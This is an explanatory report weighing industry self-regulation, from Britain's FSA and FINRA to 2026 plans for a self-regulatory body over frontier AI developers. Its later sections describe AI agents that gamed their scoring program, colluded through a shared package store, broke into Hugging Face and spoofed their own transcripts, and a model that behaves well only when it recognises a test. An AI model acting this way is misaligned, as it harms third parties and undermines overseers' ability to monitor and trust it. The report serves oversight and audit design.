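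The SIB became the Financial Services Authority (FSA) in October 1997 (Hansard (1997)) and took over banking supervision the following year. The Independent's *The Queen's Speech* reported that the FSA's legal position was unclear while it waited for legislation to replace the SROs, and that it had to rely on the powers of bodies such as the PIA. That legislation, the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, became law on June 14, 2000, and took full effect on December 1, 2001. The FSA replaced nine regulators in all, including those for insurers and building societies (mutually owned mortgage lenders).

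The new act also let the FSA fine anyone who abused the market, including people outside the industry. Previously, an SRO could discipline only those under its rules, and outsiders accused of insider dealing had to be tried in criminal court, where the standard of proof was high. Critics argued that the draft law violated the European Convention on Human Rights, so the government added protections, including changes to the procedures of an independent tribunal that would hear such cases.

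### The FSA's record

The FSA was still a private company funded by fees from the firms it regulated. But the Treasury appointed and could remove its board, so firms no longer had any right to choose who governed their regulator. If industry control had been the main reason for the SROs' failures, the FSA should have done noticeably better.

The FSA's first major failure was at Northern Rock, a bank that paid for much of its mortgage lending by borrowing in financial markets. When lending in those markets nearly stopped in August 2007, the bank ran short of cash. Customers queued to withdraw their savings that September, and the government nationalized the bank in February 2008. In an internal review, the FSA admitted that it had not supervised Northern Rock closely enough. In the wider crisis that followed, the government spent £45.5 billion rescuing Royal Bank of Scotland, which the FSA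 also supervised.

These failures show that a regulator without SROs can still miss obvious dangers, but not that the FSA was worse than the SROs, which had never been responsible for the safety of banks. The sale of payment protection insurance is a closer comparison. This insurance was supposed to cover a borrower's loan payments after illness or job loss, but banks sold it to many people who did not need it or could not have claimed on it. The FSA began regulating these sales in 2005, and banks eventually paid about £38 billion in compensation. Many of the policies dated from before 2005, so the FSA was not responsible for all the damage, but mis-selling on a huge scale clearly continued after the SROs ended.

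In 2013 two bodies took over from the FSA. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how firms treat customers and behave in markets. The *Financial Services Act 2012* gave both the power to make rules, and industry fees pay for both. Parliament returned banking supervision to the Bank of England 15 years after taking it away, but did not bring back the SROs.

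Arthur and Booth think Britain should have let exchanges regulate themselves. They argue that statutory regulators such as the FSA lacked clear accountability and that competition between exchanges protects investors better. Competition might discipline an exchange whose professional customers can compare its rules with a rival's, but it would have done little for a nurse who bought her pension from a salesperson and might not discover that this was a mistake until she retired.

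### Canada's merger

Canada had a similar problem with overlapping SROs but kept self-regulation. One SRO regulated investment dealers and monitored trading on the stock markets, while another regulated firms that sold mutual funds. Many financial groups needed a separate company under each. On January 1, 2023, the two merged into what is now the Canadian Investment Regulatory Organization. Provincial securities regulators oversee it, and most of its directors are independent.

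Canada's merger, like the one that created FINRA in 2007, shows that a country can reduce duplication among SROs without replacing them with a state-backed regulator. It does not show that Canadian investors are better protected than British ones, because the merged body is still new and a fair comparison would need to measure how much misconduct each regulator missed. Nobody can tell from the results of Britain's reform how much difference the end of self-regulation made, because the reform also merged regulators, gave them stronger powers and took banking supervision from the Bank of England, all within about four years.

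## Proposals for a self-regulatory body over frontier AI developers

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Between April and July 2026, a law student, Google, the head of Google's AI laboratory and officials in the Trump administration worked on plans for a body like FINRA to oversee these companies. Three developers then began planning one without the government. By early December, Congress had not created such a body, and the developers had made only voluntary commitments to the White House.

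### Thomas's design

Mark Thomas argued in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (April 2026) that competition makes developers less careful than they want to be. A company that spends longer on safety tests releases its models later and may lose customers and investors. Anthropic had recently abandoned a safety guarantee, explaining that it made little sense to bind itself while competitors raced ahead. If every developer had to follow the same rules, a careful company would not fall behind. Thomas also doubted that a government agency could hire enough experts or revise its rules fast enough.

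He wanted Congress to create a supervising agency and make developers join an SRO. The Frontier Model Forum, a voluntary industry body to which most leading developers already belonged, would become that SRO. For example, if a model scored above a set threshold on the Forum's test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer would have to submit further test results before releasing it. If the developer released the model anyway, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the company. If the Forum did nothing, the agency could sue.

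In July, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas 2026) added detail to the plan and changed parts of it. Any company with a model trained using at least 10^26 arithmetic operations would have to join. Only a handful of models met that threshold. Because it measures training computation rather than capability, a capability test would eventually replace it. The supervisor would control the definition of who must join, because existing members could gain from setting it a particular way.

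In April Thomas proposed giving every member a seat on the board. In July he proposed instead that members elect the industry governors, and that independent governors outnumber them by two or three. Each new independent governor would need majority support from both groups of governors. This should produce governors whom the industry respects, but it would also let the companies block a candidate known for being strict.

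Thomas also changed his funding proposal, from fees on the developers to a levy on companies that provide computing power, which would pass it on to their customers. He puts the cost of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year. To illustrate with otherwise invented numbers, an SRO that employed 200 of them and had no other costs would need $200 million a year. Ten developers would have to pay $20 million each, and the SRO would lose a tenth of its funding if one left. A levy of 0.1 percent on $200 billion of computing would raise the same amount from many more customers. But the largest developers also use the most computing power, so they would still bear much of the cost. The law would also need a way to charge companies such as Google for computing in their own data centers.

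The SRO's examiners would audit how developers choose data, train models and monitor them after release. Models used only internally would also have to pass safety tests. The SRO would impose lighter sanctions, such as extra testing, and leave large fines and the suspension of released models mostly to the supervisor. The supervisor could also require the SRO to write a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and write its own if the SRO's response was inadequate, which is a more credible threat than revoking the SRO's registration.

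### Google's plan and Hassabis's

In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal regulation, and Google chose the FINRA model. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) links to Thomas's April article and proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization," or FARO. It would start with the same 10^26 threshold. The Commerce, Treasury or Energy department could supervise it, and its board would combine independent directors with industry representatives. The proposal does not specify the proportion of each on the board or any penalties.

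This body's first task would be to oversee safety frameworks, which are developers' published commitments on which dangerous capabilities they test for and which safeguards they will then apply. Each developer would hire an independent auditor every year to check, using predefined sets of documents, whether it had followed its framework. The developer could respond to the findings before the final report went to the FARO in confidence. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would also attest that it had followed its framework.

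Common technical standards would come later. Until then, the FARO would mainly enforce rules each company had written for itself, and each company would choose its own inspector, whereas a FINRA member can neither write its own rules nor choose its inspector. Google also cites the American Medical Association as a body that enforces binding rules on its members, but American doctors do not have to join it. A better precedent on Google's list is the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the power grid under a federal agency.

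Demis Hassabis's July essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, put more emphasis on testing the models themselves. It proposed a standards body that would set benchmarks to determine which models count as "Frontier-class." Developers would voluntarily submit those models up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and to check for attempts to deceive people or evade safeguards. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

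Hassabis expects the industry to provide most of the money. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would eventually write its own secret tests, so that developers could not train their models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown in development.

FINRA mostly inspects what firms have already done and does not normally approve products before brokers sell them. The body Hassabis proposes would eventually work more like a drug regulator. The best reason for this difference is Thomas's point that nobody can compensate the victims of a catastrophe afterwards. But a regulator that decides in advance can also do more damage when it is wrong, because a mistaken refusal keeps a useful product off the market.

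### From the Treasury plan to a private authority

Days after Hassabis's essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's plan for a regulator under the SEC became public while White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it. Thomas thought the SEC had unmatched experience with SROs but lacked the expertise to judge whether a model could assist a cyber or biological attack. He preferred to build a supervisor out of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that already tests models. He also complained that the proposals so far included little detail about how such a regulator would be organized.

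The White House drafted an executive order on a public-private regulator, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of an American news report. The effort stalled after the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed new rules. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

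Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began discussing an AI safety standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for companies to coordinate on testing and audits, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies intended to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

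The proposed body's tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Some news aggregators describe it as already operating, but no established outlet had reported a launch by December 4, 2026. Reports of the plan itself rely largely on unnamed sources. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that The Next Web had not independently verified the plan.

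SAFA would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. It would also define how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself or leave that to CAISI, which some members thought had too few resources. The list of possible leaders includes people from both political parties, among them former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser, though the group had not yet approached everyone on it.

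The table compares the four more detailed plans, using Thomas's July version.

| Plan | Members | Supervisor | Board | Funding | Main powers | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | Developers above 10^26 operations, at first | New agency built from CAISI | Independent majority | Levy on computing providers | Rules, audits and tests before deployment | Extra tests from the SRO; suspensions and large fines mostly from the supervisor |
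| Google | Same initial threshold | Any of several departments | Independent and industry directors | Industry | Standards and oversight of yearly audits | None named |
| Hassabis | Developers whose models reach set benchmarks | Federal, agency not named | Includes technical experts and open-source representatives | Mostly industry | Tests before release; possible coordinated slowdown | None at first; later, no US deployment without passing |
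| SAFA | Undecided | None | Undecided | Not announced | Standards and certification of auditors | Not announced |

SAFA resembles the securities dealers' voluntary code of the 1930s, which most dealers never joined. It could attract a larger share of its industry because there are far fewer frontier developers to persuade, and its three founders build many of the leading models. But it would have no authority over a company that didn't join, and 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of assessments.

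### The White House Accord

On September 29, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that each company should have:

- technical controls that monitor what models can do and stop them from breaking into other systems
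- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed

The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop standards. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method. It creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding."

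The original text had no deadlines. On December 3, the companies met administration officials and set some, according to a White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They agreed that by December 31, 2026, they would form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. They committed to having minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, but would only "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

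AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a commentator's newsletter, objects that every signatory already had all four layers. The December dates suggest otherwise, since some companies apparently still had teams to form or auditors to hire. The newsletter is right that the accord sets no penalty for a company that does nothing. Outsiders can check whether each company names an auditor by the deadline, but they will learn little about the audit's quality unless the companies publish the results.

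### What a statute would have to do

The president can ask companies to join an SRO, but only an act of Congress can make membership compulsory. Thomas's statute would also set up the supervisor, give the SRO's rules legal force and exempt safety cooperation from the antitrust laws. *United States*, Tam's law-firm survey of the field, reports that several bipartisan bills would require audits, incident reports or tests before deployment, but that Congress has passed none of them.

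Thomas suggests two temporary measures. The president could use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial cooperation for national security, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would be exempt from antitrust liability. Federal agencies could then buy AI only from companies that followed standards approved by CAISI. This would give developers a reason to comply, though a weaker one for those that sell little to the government.

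Foreign models would be harder to control. Thomas would not let Chinese companies vote on American rules or see sensitive tests. The law would bar American cloud companies from offering a foreign model until the SRO had certified it. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the supervisor would keep a register of approved versions. Thomas concedes that a determined individual could get around these rules, but expects them to cover most business use.

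### Competitors who agree to slow down

Under the *Silver* ruling, an exchange's legal duty to police its members can excuse an otherwise illegal boycott, but SAFA would have no such duty. Competitors can often legally adopt common technical standards, but an agreement to delay products is riskier because it limits what customers can buy.

Suppose developer A could release a powerful new model in March, but developers B and C will not be ready until June. All three agree to wait until June so that an outside laboratory can finish a new safety test. The public benefits if the test finds a serious flaw. If it finds nothing, customers have waited three months and B and C have still caught up with A. A might agree because it expects to be behind next time. The agreement looks the same whether the companies care about safety or want to avoid competing.

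AI developers who coordinate for safety reasons might still violate antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was legal because it protected public safety. Hassabis's coordinated slowdown would therefore carry much less legal risk if Congress authorized it or the government ordered it.

An exemption would not satisfy Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). He has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that act as a "moat" against competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). His objection applies to rules that Congress approves as well as to private agreements. Ferguson has some influence over what happens next because he is a vice chair of the administration's AI task force and the FTC is investigating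 several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices.

Thomas replies that building a frontier model already costs billions of dollars, so the cost of complying with safety rules would keep few rivals out. This argument is convincing for a company training a very large model from scratch, but less so for a smaller developer that crosses a capability threshold cheaply, or for one that gives its model away and has no sales revenue to pay for audits. Thomas proposes giving the supervisor control of the threshold, which would help, but large companies could lobby the supervisor too.

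### Binding rules from a private board

To satisfy the private nondelegation doctrine, Thomas would have the supervisor approve every new rule. SAFA and the accord raise no nondelegation problem while they remain voluntary, and Congress could write the accord's four layers into law without creating one. But a law that required developers to follow whatever standards SAFA adopted in the future would let a private body make law without supervision.

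Enforcement would be more difficult, as FINRA found when it tried to expel Alpine Securities. A developer whose new model fails a test could keep selling its older ones, so it could survive a wait for government review more easily than an expelled broker could. But David Robinson, who recently left a senior safety job at OpenAI, says the time between generations of models is "measured in weeks," according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry to* (2026). An appeal as slow as some at the SEC would outlast the model's commercial life. Letting the developer release the model during the appeal would defeat the purpose of testing it before release.

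The supervisor would therefore need enough technical staff to confirm or overturn a refusal within days. That weakens the argument that an SRO is needed because the government cannot hire such people. Thomas avoids part of the problem by leaving most suspensions of released models to the supervisor, but his plan still requires a model to pass the SRO's tests before anyone can use it.

Thomas also sees it as an advantage that the president could not remove the SRO's board. He would limit the supervisor's power to edit rules and require the supervisor to give reasons. These limits would protect the SRO from political pressure but make it harder to argue that the government controls it. Zac Morgan of the Washington Legal Foundation raises the same objection about appointments against an AI body as against FINRA. If the courts agreed, the board would probably lose the independence Thomas wants.

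### Agencies, certifiers and state audits

Amodei has favored a government agency modeled on aviation regulation, although his company is helping to plan SAFA. The Federal Aviation Administration must certify an aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it. An AI agency with similar powers could block a model without raising the private nondelegation problem, and developers would not need to agree on when to wait. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the two companies' leaders again called for stricter rules on November 30.

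Thomas admits that Congress could give an agency the advantages he wants for an SRO, including high salaries and industry funding, but argues that it never has and has repeatedly created SROs instead. This record is a fair basis for predicting what Congress will do, but it does not show that an SRO would work better than an agency. The aviation model is also partly private, because the Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers' employees do some certification work.

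On November 10 the Australian government announced that it would legislate safety duties for frontier developers, with "significant penalties" for breaking them. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that a new public regulator would enforce the duties, with technical expertise from the existing Australian AI Safety Institute. Developers would have to allow independent evaluations and report incidents quickly. The government had not yet published a draft law or said which models the law would cover.

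Another option is to license several private certifiers. California's SB 813, still pending when Thomas wrote in April, would set up a state commission to license "independent verification organizations." A developer that passed one organization's checks could get some protection from lawsuits. Thomas objects that joining would be voluntary, so a reckless competitor could stay out. He also objects to a similar proposal for compulsory certification, because the government would have to repeat the certifiers' tests to find out whether they were any good.

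Thomas also objects that SB 813 would give developers no direct role in setting standards. That could make the standards less well informed, but it would also keep the companies from writing their own rules. Competition among certifiers may be a greater danger, since a developer could choose the most lenient one. An SRO with compulsory membership would avoid this, as would a public agency.

Some states have gone further than Congress. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028. As introduced in 2025, California's AB 1405 would have required auditors to enroll with the state.

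State audit laws can bind developers without a private rulemaker, but each state may define a good audit differently. A national SRO could set a common standard. The Trump administration also objects to rules that differ from state to state, and in December 2025 the president signed an executive order aimed at blocking state rules. If federal law replaced the state laws with a voluntary body, developers would have fewer binding duties than they have now.

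### Too weak, or too powerful?

Robinson called the accord "no substitute for hard law." In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, an essay for the Roosevelt Institute, Graham Steele (2026) accepts a narrow role for SROs but argues that they cannot replace public oversight. This criticism applies more strongly to SAFA than to Thomas's plan, in which a government agency could rewrite rules and punish developers directly, though much would depend on whether the agency used those powers.

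*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published in July by the Council on Foreign Relations and written by three policy researchers, likewise argues that whether a FINRA-style regulator works will depend on the details of its design. That warning carries more weight now that the plan closest to launch has dropped federal supervision, the part of the FINRA model that constrains the industry most.

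Others worry that the body would do too much. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told reporters that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new institution, whether or not it solves the problem. AI Central suspects that the companies hope to turn their existing practices into law and make rivals pay to catch up.

The Cato Institute prefers competition between exchanges, which suggests a broader objection to any single rulebook. But competition would do little to prevent a model from helping someone make a biological weapon, because most of the victims would not be the developer's customers. The customers might also prefer a model with fewer safeguards.

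## What an AI self-regulatory body could and could not verify

FINRA's oversight depends on rules specific enough to check, power to compel evidence, examiners who understand the business, records that don't come only from the firm, serious penalties, and a supervisor that can take over. A similar body for frontier developers could check most of their promises about procedure and re-test some of their safeguards. It would have more trouble with records, because the developer holds nearly all of them. No examination can settle whether the risk remaining after testing is acceptable.

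### Which promises an examiner can check

Google wants every safety framework to include risk thresholds with matching safeguards, security for unreleased models, a plan for serious incidents, and internal oversight. The table sorts typical commitments like these by the evidence an examiner would need.

| Evidence needed | Typical commitment | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Records | The developer ran a specified test before release | The test was too easy |
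| Records | A named executive approved the release | The executive did not read the results |
| Records | The developer reported serious incidents on time | Nobody noticed an incident |
| New technical tests | Safeguards block dangerous requests | Attackers find a method the examiners did not try |
| New technical tests | The model cannot help build a weapon | The examiners failed to bring out an ability it has |
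| New technical tests | Monitoring catches AI systems that misbehave | The misbehavior takes a new form |
| Judgment | The remaining risk is acceptable | Informed people disagree about the evidence or about how much risk to accept |

Commitments that can be verified from records alone most resemble FINRA's rules on supervision and reporting, and an ordinary auditor could check many of them. Technical tests take more skill, but outsiders already do some. METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Updates* that one of its employees spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents, and that a later team spent three weeks on OpenAI's. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities.

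Judgments about risk are much harder to examine. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of automating AI research, which relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The review called the survey weak evidence because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such surveys. An SRO could make the same criticisms and demand a better argument. But even if the SRO and the developer agreed on the probability of a disaster, they could disagree on whether to run the risk.

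FINRA's examiners make judgments too, such as whether an annuity was in a retiree's best interest. They know the customer's age and finances and can compare the sale with many earlier cases. Examiners of AI developers would have few precedents, and the people at risk would include many who never used the AI model. The supervising agency or Congress should therefore decide how much risk is acceptable, and the SRO should check whether a developer has stayed within that limit.

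### One commitment through an examination

Suppose a developer's safety framework promises that its safeguards will block at least 99 percent of requests for serious help with cyberattacks. The developer says it tested 2,000 such requests before release and only 12 got through, or 0.6 percent. (The facts and numbers in this example are invented.)

The examiners ask for the framework then in force, the test plan, all 2,000 requests and responses, and the memo approving the release. They also ask for a digital fingerprint of the tested model and its safeguards. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. The dates on these records show whether the test came before the release. If the fingerprint does not match the version that customers now use, the developer tested a different product.

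**Sample.** The developer used a computer program to label each response "blocked" or "not blocked." The examiners read a random 100 of the 1,988 "blocked" responses and find one where the model gave useful help. If 1 percent of all the "blocked" labels are wrong, the model helped with about 20 more requests than the developer counted, and the true failure rate is about 1.6 percent. But with only one error in the sample, the 95 percent confidence range for that rate runs from about 0.6 to 6 percent, so the developer may still have kept its promise.

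**Independent re-test.** The examiners write 600 new requests and send them through ordinary customer accounts that the developer cannot recognize as theirs. Eighteen requests, or 3 percent, get past the safeguards (confidence range roughly 2 to 5 percent), so the safeguards fall short on this set.

The examiners report that the developer ran its test on time but its safeguards do not meet the 99 percent standard. The developer will probably reply that the examiners' requests were unusually hard or not really dangerous. To settle this dispute, the rule has to define a "request for serious help," and independent experts may have to grade the disputed cases.

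**Remedy.** The developer limits the model's cyber features to verified customers while it improves the safeguards. The examiners then try another 600 new requests. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent, they can accept no more than one failure.

This examination would produce a useful finding within weeks, but a model that passed could still help a persistent criminal, even if the developer kept its promise exactly. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 different wordings has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one answer.

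The result would also go out of date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They recommend that audit findings expire automatically when the conditions they were based on change. An AI examiner would need to repeat the 600 requests after every significant update, whereas FINRA can go several years between examinations of a low-risk brokerage firm.

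### A model that recognizes the test

The re-test is valid only if the model treats examiners as it treats everyone else. Disguised accounts may be enough to ensure this when examiners test a filter that blocks requests. It is harder to test how a model behaves when it works alone for hours, because the model may detect from the artificial setting that it is being tested.

Suppose a model breaks its operator's rules in 2 percent of real tasks but recognizes nine out of ten tests as tests and behaves well in those. It would break the rules in only 0.2 percent of tests. In 600 tests, examiners would expect to see about one violation instead of 12, and they would have a 30 percent chance of seeing none. Running more tests would measure the 0.2 percent rate more precisely but would not reveal the 2 percent rate in real tasks.

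AI examiners could compare a model's test results with logs of its real work to check whether it behaves differently when tested. Brokerage examiners can make a similar comparison, because a firm that tidies its files before an examination cannot easily rewrite two years of customers' trades. The secret tests that Hassabis proposes, perhaps updated every quarter, would not solve the problem, because a model might still recognize an unfamiliar test from its setting and change its behavior.

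### What METR could reconstruct at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could break into software. It ran tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that use computer tools to carry out a task on their own. Each agent was supposed to exploit one specified flaw without contacting the others. Instead, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages through a shared store of software packages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

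OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate at its offices for six days over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording an agent's actions and the reasoning text it generated.

The investigators traced messages back to the agents that wrote and read them, and reconstructed events from July 10, when an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet, to the break-in the next day. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for ways to fool the program that would score them. Their reasoning text suggests that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

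Stock surveillance rarely gets this kind of evidence, because an order record does not show what the trader was thinking. Hassabis wants developers to make models' reasoning readable, and this case is a good argument for doing so. Still, the written reasoning may leave out what drove the agent's behavior, so examiners should treat it as evidence of motive rather than proof.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators needed more, and for their third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. Some of these overlapped with the first set. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 percent of the board's relevant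 activity. An SRO could use the same test on any developer, because if a transcript is missing, there will be messages that no known agent wrote.

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved. OpenAI set the dates to cover, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. None asked whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether its planned fixes were adequate, or whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. The agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems after July 13, outside the period covered.

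The investigators also relied on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of words or word fragments. OpenAI provided the computing for this, worth about $400,000, for free. About 5 percent of the agents in the incident had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model made mistakes, and its summaries sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agent under review. METR did not catch it lying but could not rule that out. An SRO could use a different company's model, but it would have to run that model on its own machines to avoid giving one developer's secrets to a competitor.

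### Invited investigators and compelled evidence

METR could investigate only because OpenAI agreed. It acknowledges that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again affected its judgment in drafting and in negotiating redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. FINRA examiners don't have this worry, because FINRA can bar brokers who refuse their demands under Rule 8210.

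In Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited the scope of a crash investigation in this way. In a letter published by Capitol Releases (2026), a senator asked OpenAI whether it had restricted METR's and Redwood's access to information. METR reported that OpenAI was forthcoming and that, except where its report noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. But the public has to trust METR on this, and a less cooperative developer could have refused to give outside investigators any access.

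Neither Hassabis's plan nor Google's, as published, gives outsiders powers like FINRA's. Hassabis's 30-day review would cover only models awaiting release. It would not have covered the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI did not intend to sell that model. The other agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on the market, but OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests to test the model's full ability. Mark Thomas's plan would do better because it covers models that developers use only internally.

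Google's yearly audits would cover the developer's procedures and products, but an auditor limited to a predefined set of documents would probably not have asked for the transcripts of a research model. Madoff's examiner had a similar problem in 2007, because the fraud was in an account not on the firm's books.

Google has reasons for these limits. A fixed list makes audits comparable and reduces the risk that an auditor leaks trade secrets. Confidential reports keep attackers from learning about security flaws, and FINRA also keeps its examination reports confidential. An SRO could start with Google's list and keep its reports confidential, provided its examiners could demand anything else they needed when something looked wrong.

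### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised something similar. Anthropic announced the first arrangement on October 15. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

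Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's permission to publish.

This improves on earlier reviews. In 2025 METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report using internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, so METR had to know what to ask for. Someone who works in the building can notice a problem that nobody thought to ask about. Allen Stanford's brokerage employees knew things that FINRA's Dallas examiners never learned, partly because the examiners did not interview them. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, which would help for the same reason.

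Anthropic compares its evaluators to the inspectors whom banking regulators place permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But a bank cannot choose or dismiss its inspectors. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," whereas large banks get whole teams. His point about numbers is fair, though six people can still learn a lot about one subject.

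Redactions can also prevent readers from checking a report's conclusions. In November, METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, based on a separate project that used the company's internal data. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that the company had "redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the details would help competitors go faster. If so, a supervising agency should see the full report even when the public cannot.

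| Arrangement | When outsiders can look | What they can see | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA examination | At any time | Whatever records and testimony FINRA demands for the examination | The firm and FINRA, unless FINRA brings a case |
| Hassabis's review | Up to 30 days before release | Models that developers share, voluntarily at first | Not specified |
| Google's audit | Once a year | Predefined documents | The developer and the regulatory body |
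| METR at OpenAI | Six days after the incident | Data that OpenAI agreed to supply | The public, after redactions |
| METR at Anthropic | Continuously | Most internal systems, by agreement | The public, after narrower redactions |

A statute could bring the last arrangement closer to FINRA's by letting the SRO choose the evaluators and forbidding developers to exclude them.

### What would serve as the trade record

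In the stock market, a broker and an exchange each report the same order, so one firm cannot easily invent or hide it. AI developers have detailed logs, but few of those logs have a matching record from an independent party.

| Record | Who holds it | Possible outside check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used to train a model | The developer, and a cloud company if the developer rents | The cloud company's bills | Bills do not show what the chips were doing |
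| Tests before release | The developer | An outside evaluator's own results | The developer can leave out tests that went badly |
| Customers' use of a model | The developer and its customers | Customers' copies, or test accounts | Customers' data are private, and anyone can run an open-weight model without sending logs to its developer |
| Agents' actions | The developer | Logs of the outside systems that agents contact | Agents may alter or erase the developer's copy |

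Training is probably the easiest activity to confirm from outside. Take a training run of 10^26 operations, the initial threshold in Thomas's and Google's plans. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second (an assumed round figure), the run takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 69 million chip-hours. That would occupy 50,000 chips for 58 days, which a cloud company could hardly overlook. A developer could split the work among three cloud companies, so somebody would have to add up their records, as FINRA does with orders on different exchanges. The check fails for a company such as Google that trains models in its own data centers.

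Agents' logs are the most useful records for investigating misbehavior and also the easiest to corrupt. The agents at OpenAI generated reasoning about how a scoring program might read their transcripts, and at least a fifth of the agents in METR's data showed a clear interest in tampering with the transcripts. Some developed a way to run one command while the transcript showed another. In one test, the transcript showed a command that should have printed "REAL," but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST."

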